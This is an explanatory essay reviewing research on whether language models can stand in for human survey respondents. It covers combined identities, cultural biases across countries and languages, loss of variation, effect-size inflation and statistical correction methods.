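People belong to many groups at once, and simulated respondents seem most useful for rare combinations of groups. According to Rennard and Xypolopoulos, one wave of a major American survey may include only about thirty Black Republicans, while a model can supply a thousand at little cost. They therefore tested whether a model given two identities uses both.

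Among real people, the effects of two identities are close to additive:

difference for both ≈ difference for the first + difference for the second,

where each difference is between a group and the whole population. Suppose 50% of the population agrees with a statement, along with 60% of Republicans and 35% of Black respondents. The differences are +10 and −15, so about 45% of Black Republicans should agree. A model that ignores one of the identities would give 60% or 35%.

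Models also make errors for each identity on its own, and these errors can be used to infer which identities a model draws on when it portrays someone with two. If a model uses both, its error for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of its errors for Black people and for Republicans. If it uses only one, its error should resemble the error for that identity alone. The error for a single identity was the better match in 75% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model.

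Even if a model combined two identities perfectly, random variation would make one identity alone the best match in some comparisons. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated that this would happen in 40% of comparisons if GPT-4o-mini always added the two effects, and in 84% if it always dropped one. The measured figure was 78%, much closer to the second estimate. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 79% and 78%. Telling models to combine both identities did not help, nor did asking them to reason step by step. With three identities, the sum of all three was the best match in only 8% to 10% of comparisons, so models generally used one or two.

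When models kept one identity and dropped another, they kept the more influential one only slightly more often than chance. Relative to each identity's real influence, they kept gender 12.5 percentage points too often, race 9.5 points too rarely and religion 5 points too rarely. GPT-4o-mini dropped minority identities (Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish) 19 to 23 points too often, but kept White identity 16 points too often. Two open models neglected race and religion about as much before preference tuning as after it, which suggests that the pattern comes from the training text.

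The models were no less accurate on combinations that run against stereotype, such as Republican atheists, than on common ones, once Rennard and Xypolopoulos allowed for the small number of real respondents. Adding up the real survey differences for each identity was much more accurate for both kinds, with an average error of about 6%, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who has ordinary survey data on Black people and on Republicans can therefore estimate the views of Black Republicans more accurately with this calculation than with a model.

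Adding a trait can sometimes change a model's answers drastically. In a real survey, the answers of women must equal the combined answers of all the subgroups of women, weighted by size:

share of women who agree = sum over subgroups of (subgroup's share of women × share of the subgroup who agree).

Li and colleagues call this property structural consistency, and the models lacked it on abortion. When the prompt gave a person's sex, race and education, or fewer of these traits, GPT-4 most often answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When the researchers added religion and combined the results for the subgroups, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Half of the real survey respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second. The chance that GPT-4's answer matched that of a randomly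 chosen woman in the survey fell from about 50% to about 35%.

This result can be consistent with models' tendency to drop religion, because they drop it only somewhat too often on average across surveys on many topics, and text about abortion probably mentions religion more than most text does. Researchers can't assume that an extra trait will have no effect, or that its effect will be an improvement.

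Longer persona descriptions don't reliably solve the problem either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues started with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and personal background. In one 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the average distance between the internal representations of different personas fell from 14.4 to 5.9. These distances don't measure differences in answers, but the richer personas also did worse in a test of predicting whether marketing emails would get many clicks. Detailed customer profiles were right 59% of the time, compared with 70% for personas with only age and gender.

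### When a group label does harm

Wang and colleagues argue that replacing people with these simulations particularly harms marginalized groups, because it repeats ways others have already silenced them. For example, many autistic people want inclusion and less stigma, but caretakers and relatives speaking for them have drawn attention to medical treatment instead. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to learn about blindness, although blindfolded people don't deal with the world as blind people do. Using a model that gives an outsider's idea of a blind person's opinions continues this practice, and it costs less than asking a blind person.

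The loss of variety does a different kind of harm. Black people have long been portrayed as all alike, and treating women as a uniform group has hidden how Black women's experiences differ from White women's. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments in which seeing a group as more varied reduced prejudice and discrimination. Uniform portrayals might have the opposite effect, but neither team measured what readers came to believe, so the size of this harm is unknown.

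Better models would answer only part of the objection, because even a perfectly accurate simulation would leave people out of research and decisions that concern them. A defender could reply that surveys already leave out most people, and that a simulation may be better than no information about a group that researchers can't reach. But the simulation would have to be accurate, and the tests of combined identities suggest that models are unreliable for these rare groups.

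Wang and colleagues find group labels easier to defend when simulated answers supplement human ones (as in a pilot study), when a study with people would cost too much, or when the material would distress participants. Labels are hardest to justify for questions whose answers depend on having the identity, such as what it is like to be a woman in America. They are somewhat easier to justify for questions about political opinions, which identity influences but does not determine.

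They consider an identity label more acceptable for tasks such as rating whether messages are toxic, where they found no sign that models imitated outsiders. But that was because the identities made very little difference to the answers. When a label barely changes a model's ratings, it does little harm, but researchers also have little reason to use it.

Some researchers add group labels only to get a wider range of ideas, for example about how a new app might cause harm. Wang and colleagues warn that this can encourage essentialization, or treating an identity as a fixed set of characteristics. When asked to comment on a friend's social media post as a Black woman, GPT-4 wrote openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while as a White man it wrote "Hey buddy". Wang and colleagues also found the labels unnecessary, because in every model at least one of the alternatives they tried produced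 as wide a range of answers as race, gender, age or disability did. These alternatives included personality types, astrological signs and short invented biographies.

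## How models represent cultures

A model with no persona still gives answers that some populations would find more familiar than others. If it returns an average, that could be the average of humanity, of people who write online, or of the citizens of a few rich countries. Researchers have compared models' answers with international surveys to find out whose average it is. They have also tried to shift the answers toward a particular culture by naming a country or asking in its language.

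### Whose answers early models gave

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 survey variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

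In their main test, Atari and colleagues scored each nation's similarity to GPT by correlating GPT's answers with the nation's average answers across all the variables. They then compared these scores with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The correlation was −0.70, so the more a population differed from Americans, the less GPT's answers generally resembled that population's.

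Similarity also rose with a country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (r = 0.85), its income per person (0.85) and the share of its people online (0.69). GPT's answers may reflect wealth and internet access as much as anything specifically American. The similarity scores use national averages, so, like the 0.95 in the study of moral judgments, they don't measure whether GPT reproduced disagreement among people.

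GPT's resemblance to people in WEIRD societies extended beyond opinions to how it grouped words and described the average person. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Across 20 such triads, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When Atari and colleagues asked GPT how an average person might describe themselves, it mostly listed personal characteristics, whereas people in less WEIRD societies more often mention family and social roles.

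A national average also doesn't show which of a country's people a model resembles. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups. They scored each pair as 1 minus the distance between the model's answers and the group's, so a perfect match scores 1. The distance is how far one set of answers would have to shift along the answer scale to match the other, as a fraction of the whole scale. The table compares OpenAI's davinci, which had no alignment tuning, with the alignment-tuned text-davinci-003.

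| | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched liberals best, but it matched every political group less well than davinci did. Part of the decline probably comes from the tuned model nearly always picking one option, which misses everyone in the group who chose another. Tuned models also moved toward the views of educated and wealthy people. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Even the generally liberal models expressed conservative views on religion.

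In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested one of Anthropic's models on 2,556 questions from international surveys. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, they found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. The model's answers could also differ greatly from those of people in the countries it resembled most. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

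*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map uses ten survey questions to score each country on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. When told to answer as "an average human being", GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values but differed in how secular their answers were.

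These models are now old, but the default has probably not changed much. IT Brief Australia reports that Atari's team got largely the same results when it repeated its analysis with newer models and with the questions translated into Spanish.

### Naming a country

The simplest way to change the default is to name a country in the prompt. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, rather than as an average human being, its mean distance from the real positions of 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the instruction did not help for 29% of countries and territories. For Finland, it raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

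Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of naming a country in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They gave four newer models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to the real survey answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The gap with that baseline prompt was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

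| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says where they are from | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Part of the remaining gap was impossible to close because each model gave one answer per question, which Wedgwood and colleagues compared with the whole spread of human answers. If 60% of people in a country answer yes and 40% answer no, the best single answer still leaves a gap of 0.4.

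The improvement was greatest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for questions about religion. It was small for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions made the match worse. This fits the evidence that models exaggerate differences between countries. Exaggeration does little harm if a country is far from the default, but it can make an answer worse if it was already close. Models also did badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages, one each for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

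Newer models place countries more accurately on the cultural map. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate what share of a country's population would choose each survey answer. The models generally placed 40 countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, though the placements typically lagged by several years.

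The models roughly matched where countries stood but were less accurate about how countries' answers changed over time. Daryani and colleagues also gave the models the year of each survey round, going back to about 1999, and compared changes in the models' answers with changes in the survey results. The models reproduced only part of the real change and showed change in countries where the survey results had barely moved. They rarely reproduced reversals in direction.

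### Changing the language

A user can also ask the question in another language without naming a country. To test this, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Dolan (2026) describes their *Nature Human Behaviour* study in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*.

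Both models gave more group-oriented answers in Chinese than in English. When asked to represent a person's relationships with pairs of circles, they chose circles that overlapped more. They were also more likely to explain behaviour by the situation than by personality, and to reject a logically valid argument whose conclusion was implausible, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* reports that the language also affected practical advice, with GPT favouring an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. Telling the models in English to answer as an average person living in China produced much the same shift as asking in Chinese.

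Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, found almost no effect of language when they ran similar tests with more questions on eight newer models. Only a few models answered differently depending on the language, and only on some tasks. But this was not an exact replication. Sun and Wang wrote their own test items because the originals were unavailable, and they required the models to give reasons. In the test about explaining behaviour, they also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have hidden an effect of language.

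In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who had no energy and could not concentrate. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they were to recommend a therapist. The researchers varied the language of the message, English or Chinese, separately from the country in the prompt, which told the model to answer like someone from the United States or China. They ran each combination 100 times.

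ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both recommended a therapist more strongly in English than in Chinese. ChatGPT-4o's average was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3's was 70 and 46. Earlier research would predict this direction, because Chinese–English bilinguals have expressed more positive attitudes to mental health care in English. The effect of naming a country was less predictable. DeepSeek-V3 recommended a therapist more strongly for the United States (65) than for China (52), while ChatGPT-4o showed no significant difference. ChatGPT-4o also rated the friend as slightly more depressed when the prompt named China. Jia and colleagues used only one message and no human participants, so they could not tell whether any of these shifts were the right size.

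Other recent studies suggest that the language of a prompt affects models' answers but does not reliably bring them closer to the answers of that language's speakers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a prompt in the user's native language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist than an English prompt naming the same country. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that models treat different political positions as neutral depending on the language of the prompt. However, these shifts did not significantly track speakers' values, as expressed in the World Values Survey, on any of the 14 topics studied.

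People in East Asia typically pay more attention to the background of a scene than Americans do, but Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found a reversal in models, which described more of the objects in a picture when prompted in English than in Chinese. They cite evidence that models process ideas from different languages in a largely shared, English-centred way, which would help explain why changing the language doesn't reliably change the culture reflected in the answers. Spanish, Arabic and English are also each spoken in many countries, so writing a prompt in Spanish doesn't specify whether the model should answer as a Mexican or an Argentine.

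### Disagreement inside a country

Most of these studies measure whether an answer moves toward a country's average. That is a poor test of how well a model represents the country's people, because views differ more within countries than between them. The cultural map reduces each country to a single point. Daryani and colleagues asked for a distribution of answers, but the map shows only its average.

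Durmus and colleagues give an example in which naming a country changed a model's answer but did not capture the disagreement within that country. They asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. When no country was named, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, although about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose it. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, though 42% of Russians chose "morally acceptable". The model portrayed Russians as largely conservative on the question when they were divided, and its error on "morally unacceptable" for Russians grew from about 30 points to about 43.

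Developers can also train a model on survey answers from different countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on answers from 14 countries. The models then answered as individual respondents, with personas that included nationality, sex, age, education and social class. Training brought all six closer to the real answers but made their own answers less varied. People used 3.61 different options per question on average, while the models used 2.06 to 2.66 before training and 1.06 to 1.71 afterwards. On trust in people of other nationalities, 54% of real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

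Zhang and colleagues' accuracy measure helps explain why both things happened at once. They compared each simulated answer with a real person's and gave partial credit for near misses, so a model could score well by repeating a popular or middling answer. But this scoring method can't explain the answers about trust, where the models settled on an option most people did not choose.

The result also seems to conflict with the work of Skobelev and colleagues, who restored variety by training models on enough survey answers. They compared how much a model's answers vary with how much people's do, which a score for individual matches doesn't measure. A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other, so a closer match with a culture isn't evidence that the model has kept the disagreements within that culture.

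Changing the prompt's language can also remove variation. DeepSeek-V3 rated the friend's depression at exactly 40 in all 200 runs of the Chinese prompt, whichever country the prompt named. Differences between runs are a poor substitute for differences between people, but a user who asked in Chinese would have seen no sign that another judgment was possible.

### People missing from the text

When a prompt names a country, the model can only draw on what it has learned about that country. Atari and colleagues point out that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate or online, and that their writing is harder for AI companies to obtain. English is also heavily overrepresented. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which creators from Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the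 total.

People who leave few written records may still appear in a model's training text, but mostly through other people's descriptions. Much of what a model can learn about the Hadza or the Tsimane, for example, probably comes from anthropologists. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with blind people, whom outsiders often write about. The problem is worse for an oral culture, because its members may have written almost nothing to balance the outsiders' accounts. Translating a prompt into a small language can't supply the missing text.

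The World Values Survey mostly interviews people face to face at home, so it can include those who are offline or can't read. But Daryani and colleagues found that questions missing from the survey were concentrated on sensitive political and moral subjects in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, where a model's answers particularly need checking. Many small populations within countries have no survey results, so nobody knows how badly models represent them.

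### Whether models cover more people than student samples

Abdurahman and colleagues argue that replacing people with models would be a step backward, because researchers coined the term WEIRD to encourage psychologists to recruit more widely, and models bring back the same narrow population. They reject a possible defense of simulated respondents, which is that psychology already relies on a tiny part of humanity, while a model has learned from the writing of far more populations than a class of American undergraduates could represent and can answer as a Jordanian or a Kenyan at almost no cost.

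Abdurahman and colleagues are right about a model's default answers, but their objection is weaker when the prompt names a country. Current models can estimate reasonably well how religious Jordanians are, which a researcher could not learn from a sample of American students. Such an estimate is better than assuming everyone resembles the students when a researcher is choosing which countries to study or guessing the direction in which they will differ.

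Models' broad coverage is less useful for finding out something new. The evidence that they can place countries accurately comes from countries covered by the World Values Survey, whose published results may have been in their training data. A researcher interested in those countries can use the survey itself, which also records how people disagree. A model's answer would be more valuable for a population that nobody has surveyed, but the only way to check it would be to ask the people. A student sample is narrow, but the researcher knows who took part and can see how much they differ.

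## What missing variation does to research findings

Researchers need realistic variation even if they only want to know whether a treatment works on average, because the usual statistics compare the average difference with the spread of the answers. If the spread is wrong, these statistics can mislead even when every average is right.

### Effect sizes, significance and correlations

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d:

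d = (treated average − untreated average) ÷ standard deviation.

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 20. Then d is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. If a model reproduces the averages with and without the message, but its answers have a standard deviation of only 8, d is 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person who saw the message scores above a random person who didn't 57% of the time among real people and 67% in the simulation.

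Significance tests change in the same way. With 50 participants in each group, the earlier formula gives a t of 1.25 for the people and 3.1 for the model. A result usually counts as significant when t is above about 2, so the same 5-point difference is inconclusive among people and clearly significant in the simulation.

Researchers can easily generate many simulated answers, which makes this worse. With 1,000 answers in each group, a spurious difference of one point, perhaps caused by a quirk of wording, gives a t of 2.8. A significance test on simulated answers can only indicate whether more runs of the same model would show the same difference, not whether people would.

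Missing variation can raise or lower correlations. Suppose two equal-sized groups average 45 and 55 on each of two questions, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group, and the two answers are uncorrelated within each group. Across both groups combined, the correlation between the questions is 25 ÷ 425, or 0.06. If a model keeps the averages but shrinks each group's standard deviation to 8, the correlation rises to 25 ÷ 89, or 0.28. If the model instead gives both groups the same average, the correlation falls to zero.

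Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found inflated correlations in simulated answers about climate change. Among people, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with a basic prompt and 0.75 with instructions to reason from a theory linking values to behaviour. Missing individual variation could produce the inflation, but Li and Ji suspect that the models also infer people's actions from their beliefs.

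A model can get the average effect right and the effects on subgroups wrong. Suppose a message raises women's support by 8 points and men's by 2, for an average of 5. A model that ignores gender might predict 5 points for both groups, and one that exaggerates gender differences might predict 14 for women and −4 for men. Both models get the average right, but a researcher using the second would conclude that the message lowers men's support.

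### When every run gives the same answer

If the answers don't vary at all, the standard deviation is zero and d can't be calculated. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) had this problem in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They tested text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used, on studies from Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 psychology findings with large new samples. They ran 14 of the studies about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1, following an analysis plan they had registered in advance. The other 14 were unsuitable, for example because they used pictures.

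The researchers could not carry out the plan for six of the 14 studies, because the model gave the same answer to a key question in at least 99% of runs. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions of opinion almost as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. The table shows some of these questions and what happened when they reversed the order of the options.

| | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
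|---|---|---|---|
| Describes itself or themselves as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |
| Prefers a film star's kiss to $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Thinks it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people | 83% | 100% | over 99% |
| Would let a supermarket use footage of them in a commercial | 54% | over 99% | 92% |
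| Would go to a distant store for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Would go to a distant store for the same discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | over 99% |

The last two rows show how a finding can vanish. People were more willing to travel when the discount was on the cheap item, even though they would save the same amount either way. GPT-3.5 always chose to travel, so this effect did not appear in its answers.

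The researchers meant to use the political question to divide participants into liberals and conservatives and compare their moral values. Of 1,030 runs, 1,026 (99.6%) chose "strongly conservative" and the other four chose moderate, so there were no liberals to compare. When the options ran in the opposite order, 99.3% of runs chose "strongly liberal". The model almost always picked the last option, so its answers were not evidence of a political opinion.

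When Park and colleagues retested nine uniform answers with the options reversed, six persisted. When prompts for the trolley question described people with random combinations of traits such as age, race and religion, the model still answered in all 982 runs that pushing the man was wrong.

Of the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original findings of three, and the human participants in Many Labs 2 reproduced those of four. That difference is too small to matter, but some of GPT-3.5's effect sizes were far from the human ones. People tend to judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, which psychologists call the less-is-better effect. The effect size was 0.69 in the original study, 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. If the model's averages were as far apart as people's, its standard deviation would have to be about a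 twelfth of theirs.

Even a very large effect in a model's answers could be in the wrong direction. Participants in Many Labs 2 thought a student was slightly more likely to be called on in class if the student had not prepared (d = 0.18). GPT-3.5's answers showed a large effect in the opposite direction (d = −2.49).

Text-davinci-003 is an early model, and later models are much better at some of these tasks. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had models forecast the effect sizes in a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. But forecasting effects is a different task from answering as a participant, and GPT-4's answers were also nearly unanimous within most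 subgroups when Li and colleagues asked it about abortion.

### Significant effects that people do not show

Cui, Li and Zhou tested GPT-4 on 154 psychology experiments in an early version of their work, *Can AI replace human subjects?* The experiments had 618 main effects (average effects of a treatment) and 138 interactions (effects that depend on something else, such as the participant's gender). According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

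A model that misjudges how people differ should do worse on interactions. But in the four large replication projects mentioned earlier, only about one in five published interactions replicated with human participants. In some of the cases where GPT-4 failed to reproduce an interaction, the original finding may have been wrong.

Cui, Li and Zhou's 2025 version covered 156 experiments and several models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. On sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

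Together, the 81% and 83% figures suggest that a simulation could fail to separate real effects from false ones. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 possible effects, of which 20 are real. At those rates, about 16 of the real effects and 66 of the others would come out significant. About 80% of the apparent discoveries would be false, the same share as among the ideas the researcher started with. This is a pessimistic case, because the two figures are maximums that may come from different models, and a human study can miss an effect that exists. Still, when there is no effect, a conventional test should find one only about 5% of the time.

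### Average effects that models predict well

The best evidence in favour of simulated respondents comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with a total of 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as people from a representative sample would after seeing each version of the material, then compared its average answers across versions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

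The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlations stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have been repeating memorized results.

Missing variation need not affect this kind of prediction, because each predicted effect is a difference between two averages. That difference could be right even if all the simulated respondents within a condition gave the same answer. The result is therefore compatible with the failures Park and colleagues found, which mostly involved statistics that depend on how much answers vary.

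But GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. The narrow spread of its answers can't fully explain this. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 of the predicted comparisons and divided both the real and the simulated differences by the standard deviation of people's answers. Even then, the squared error of GPT-4's predictions was only 10% lower than if it had predicted no effect every time. It was 66% lower once they shrank the predictions by a factor calculated from the other studies. GPT-4 had therefore exaggerated the differences between averages, but consistently enough that human results from similar experiments could correct much of the error.

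Accuracy was lower in a second collection of 15 "megastudies", which each test many treatments at once, but it was still comparable to that of experts' combined forecasts. Bickley also points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

### Simulations as pilot studies

Results like these have encouraged researchers to use models for pilot studies. In 2025 Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in a position paper that simulations are a promising research method. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* reports that they were optimistic because even rough methods had already worked fairly well, and that Anthis thought another year's work could bring substantial improvements. In a pilot study, a researcher could simulate responses to 50 versions of a health message and then test the most promising five on people. If the simulation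 were wrong, the researcher would waste some money but would not publish the simulated result as a finding.

This is a sensible use of a model that ranks treatments well, but a pilot also helps researchers decide how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group. That is about 250 for the real d of 0.25 in the policy example, but only about 40 for the simulated d of 0.63. A researcher who recruited 40 per group would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the real effect, and might abandon a message that works.

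Ranking is also harder when the real effects are small, as many in psychology are. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes simulations of four social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, that correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two they got wrong were among the smaller effects.

### What a match with people establishes

Researchers often compare a model with people in one study and then rely on it in other studies where they have no human data. This is reasonable only if the first comparison was a demanding test. Shao and colleagues propose checking whether a prediction of no effect would also have passed that test.

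They count a simulated effect as a match if it is statistically within 0.20 standard deviations of the human one. A prediction of zero passes this test when

size of human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < 0.20,

where the standard error measures how uncertain the human estimate is. If people show an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06, the sum is about 0.15, and zero passes. A researcher can work this out before running any model.

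GPT-4 matched people in 58 of the 156 comparisons. Predicting zero every time would have matched in 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, so the number of matches is no evidence that GPT-4 can predict what a treatment does. The 16 matches that predicting zero would have missed are good evidence that it can, because a model with equally noisy predictions and no response to the treatments would have produced only about 1.6 of them.

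Shao and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer as 4,003 Americans from an earlier experiment, in which some participants read that 79% of the public thought Americans should try to fight global warming. The message changed people's intentions to speak out by only 0.007 standard deviations, and Sonnet's estimate of 0.028 was close enough to count as a match. But it changed people's beliefs about what others think and do by 0.351 standard deviations, while Sonnet's answers changed by only 0.065. A researcher who checked only intentions would have missed how little the message changed the simulated participants' beliefs. This result is also an exception, because simulations usually exaggerate effects.

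Checking that simulated answers look realistic, another common test, doesn't guarantee that the simulated effects are accurate. Suppose people's average support rises from 60 in one condition to 62 in the other. If a simulation gives 50 and 52, both averages are 10 points too low, but the effect of 2 is exactly right because equal errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. If another simulation gives 59 and 65, its averages are much closer, but its effect of 6 is three times too large because its errors differ between the conditions.

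Li and Ji measured how accurately the same simulations predicted individual answers and treatment effects. They gave three small language models the profiles of participants in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,508 people in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points, about as much as those of two simple statistical models fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But their predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the statistical models'. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

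Choosing a prompt for its realistic answers could make the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Showing the models answers from similar respondents gave the smallest errors in individual answers, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The prompt based on a theory of values and behaviour gave the most accurate effects, with errors of 5.4 to 5.8 points. But it had also raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, so a simulation can improve on one statistic while badly distorting another.

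*This human study did not involve human subjects* sets out the conditions under which models could replace people without any correction. The material must not have been in the training data, because success on familiar material may not carry over to new material. The model's errors must also leave the quantity of interest unchanged, and small errors can still change it. If a model overestimates Democrats' donations by $2 and underestimates Republicans' by $2, the overall average may be right, but the gap between the parties is wrong by $4. In one simulation that the paper cites, labels that were 90% accurate led to estimates that were off by about 30%, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

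A single successful comparison can't establish either condition. The first is hard to check because companies rarely disclose what their best models were trained on, though researchers can use studies newer than the training data. The second is hard to check without the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. Forecasters can predict an election without interviewing voters, and the vote count will show how accurate they were. But a measurement has to be connected to something that already exists. Simulated treatment effects are easier to defend as forecasts than as measurements, if someone later runs the experiment.

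### Correcting a model with a human sample

Researchers can also use a model without trusting it, by asking some people the same questions and using their answers to correct the model's. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the main example is prediction-powered inference. For an average, the formula is

corrected average = human average + λ × (model's average for many profiles − model's average for the people surveyed),

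where λ is a number that determines how much weight the model gets.

Suppose 100 randomly chosen residents of a city rate a policy, and their average is 52. A model's predicted ratings average 60 for the same 100 people and 58 for 10,000 other profiles from the same population. The model is 8 points too high for the people surveyed, but its average for them is also 2 points higher than for the other profiles, which suggests that the sample happened to include unusually favourable people. With λ at 1, the corrected average is 52 + (58 − 60), or 50.

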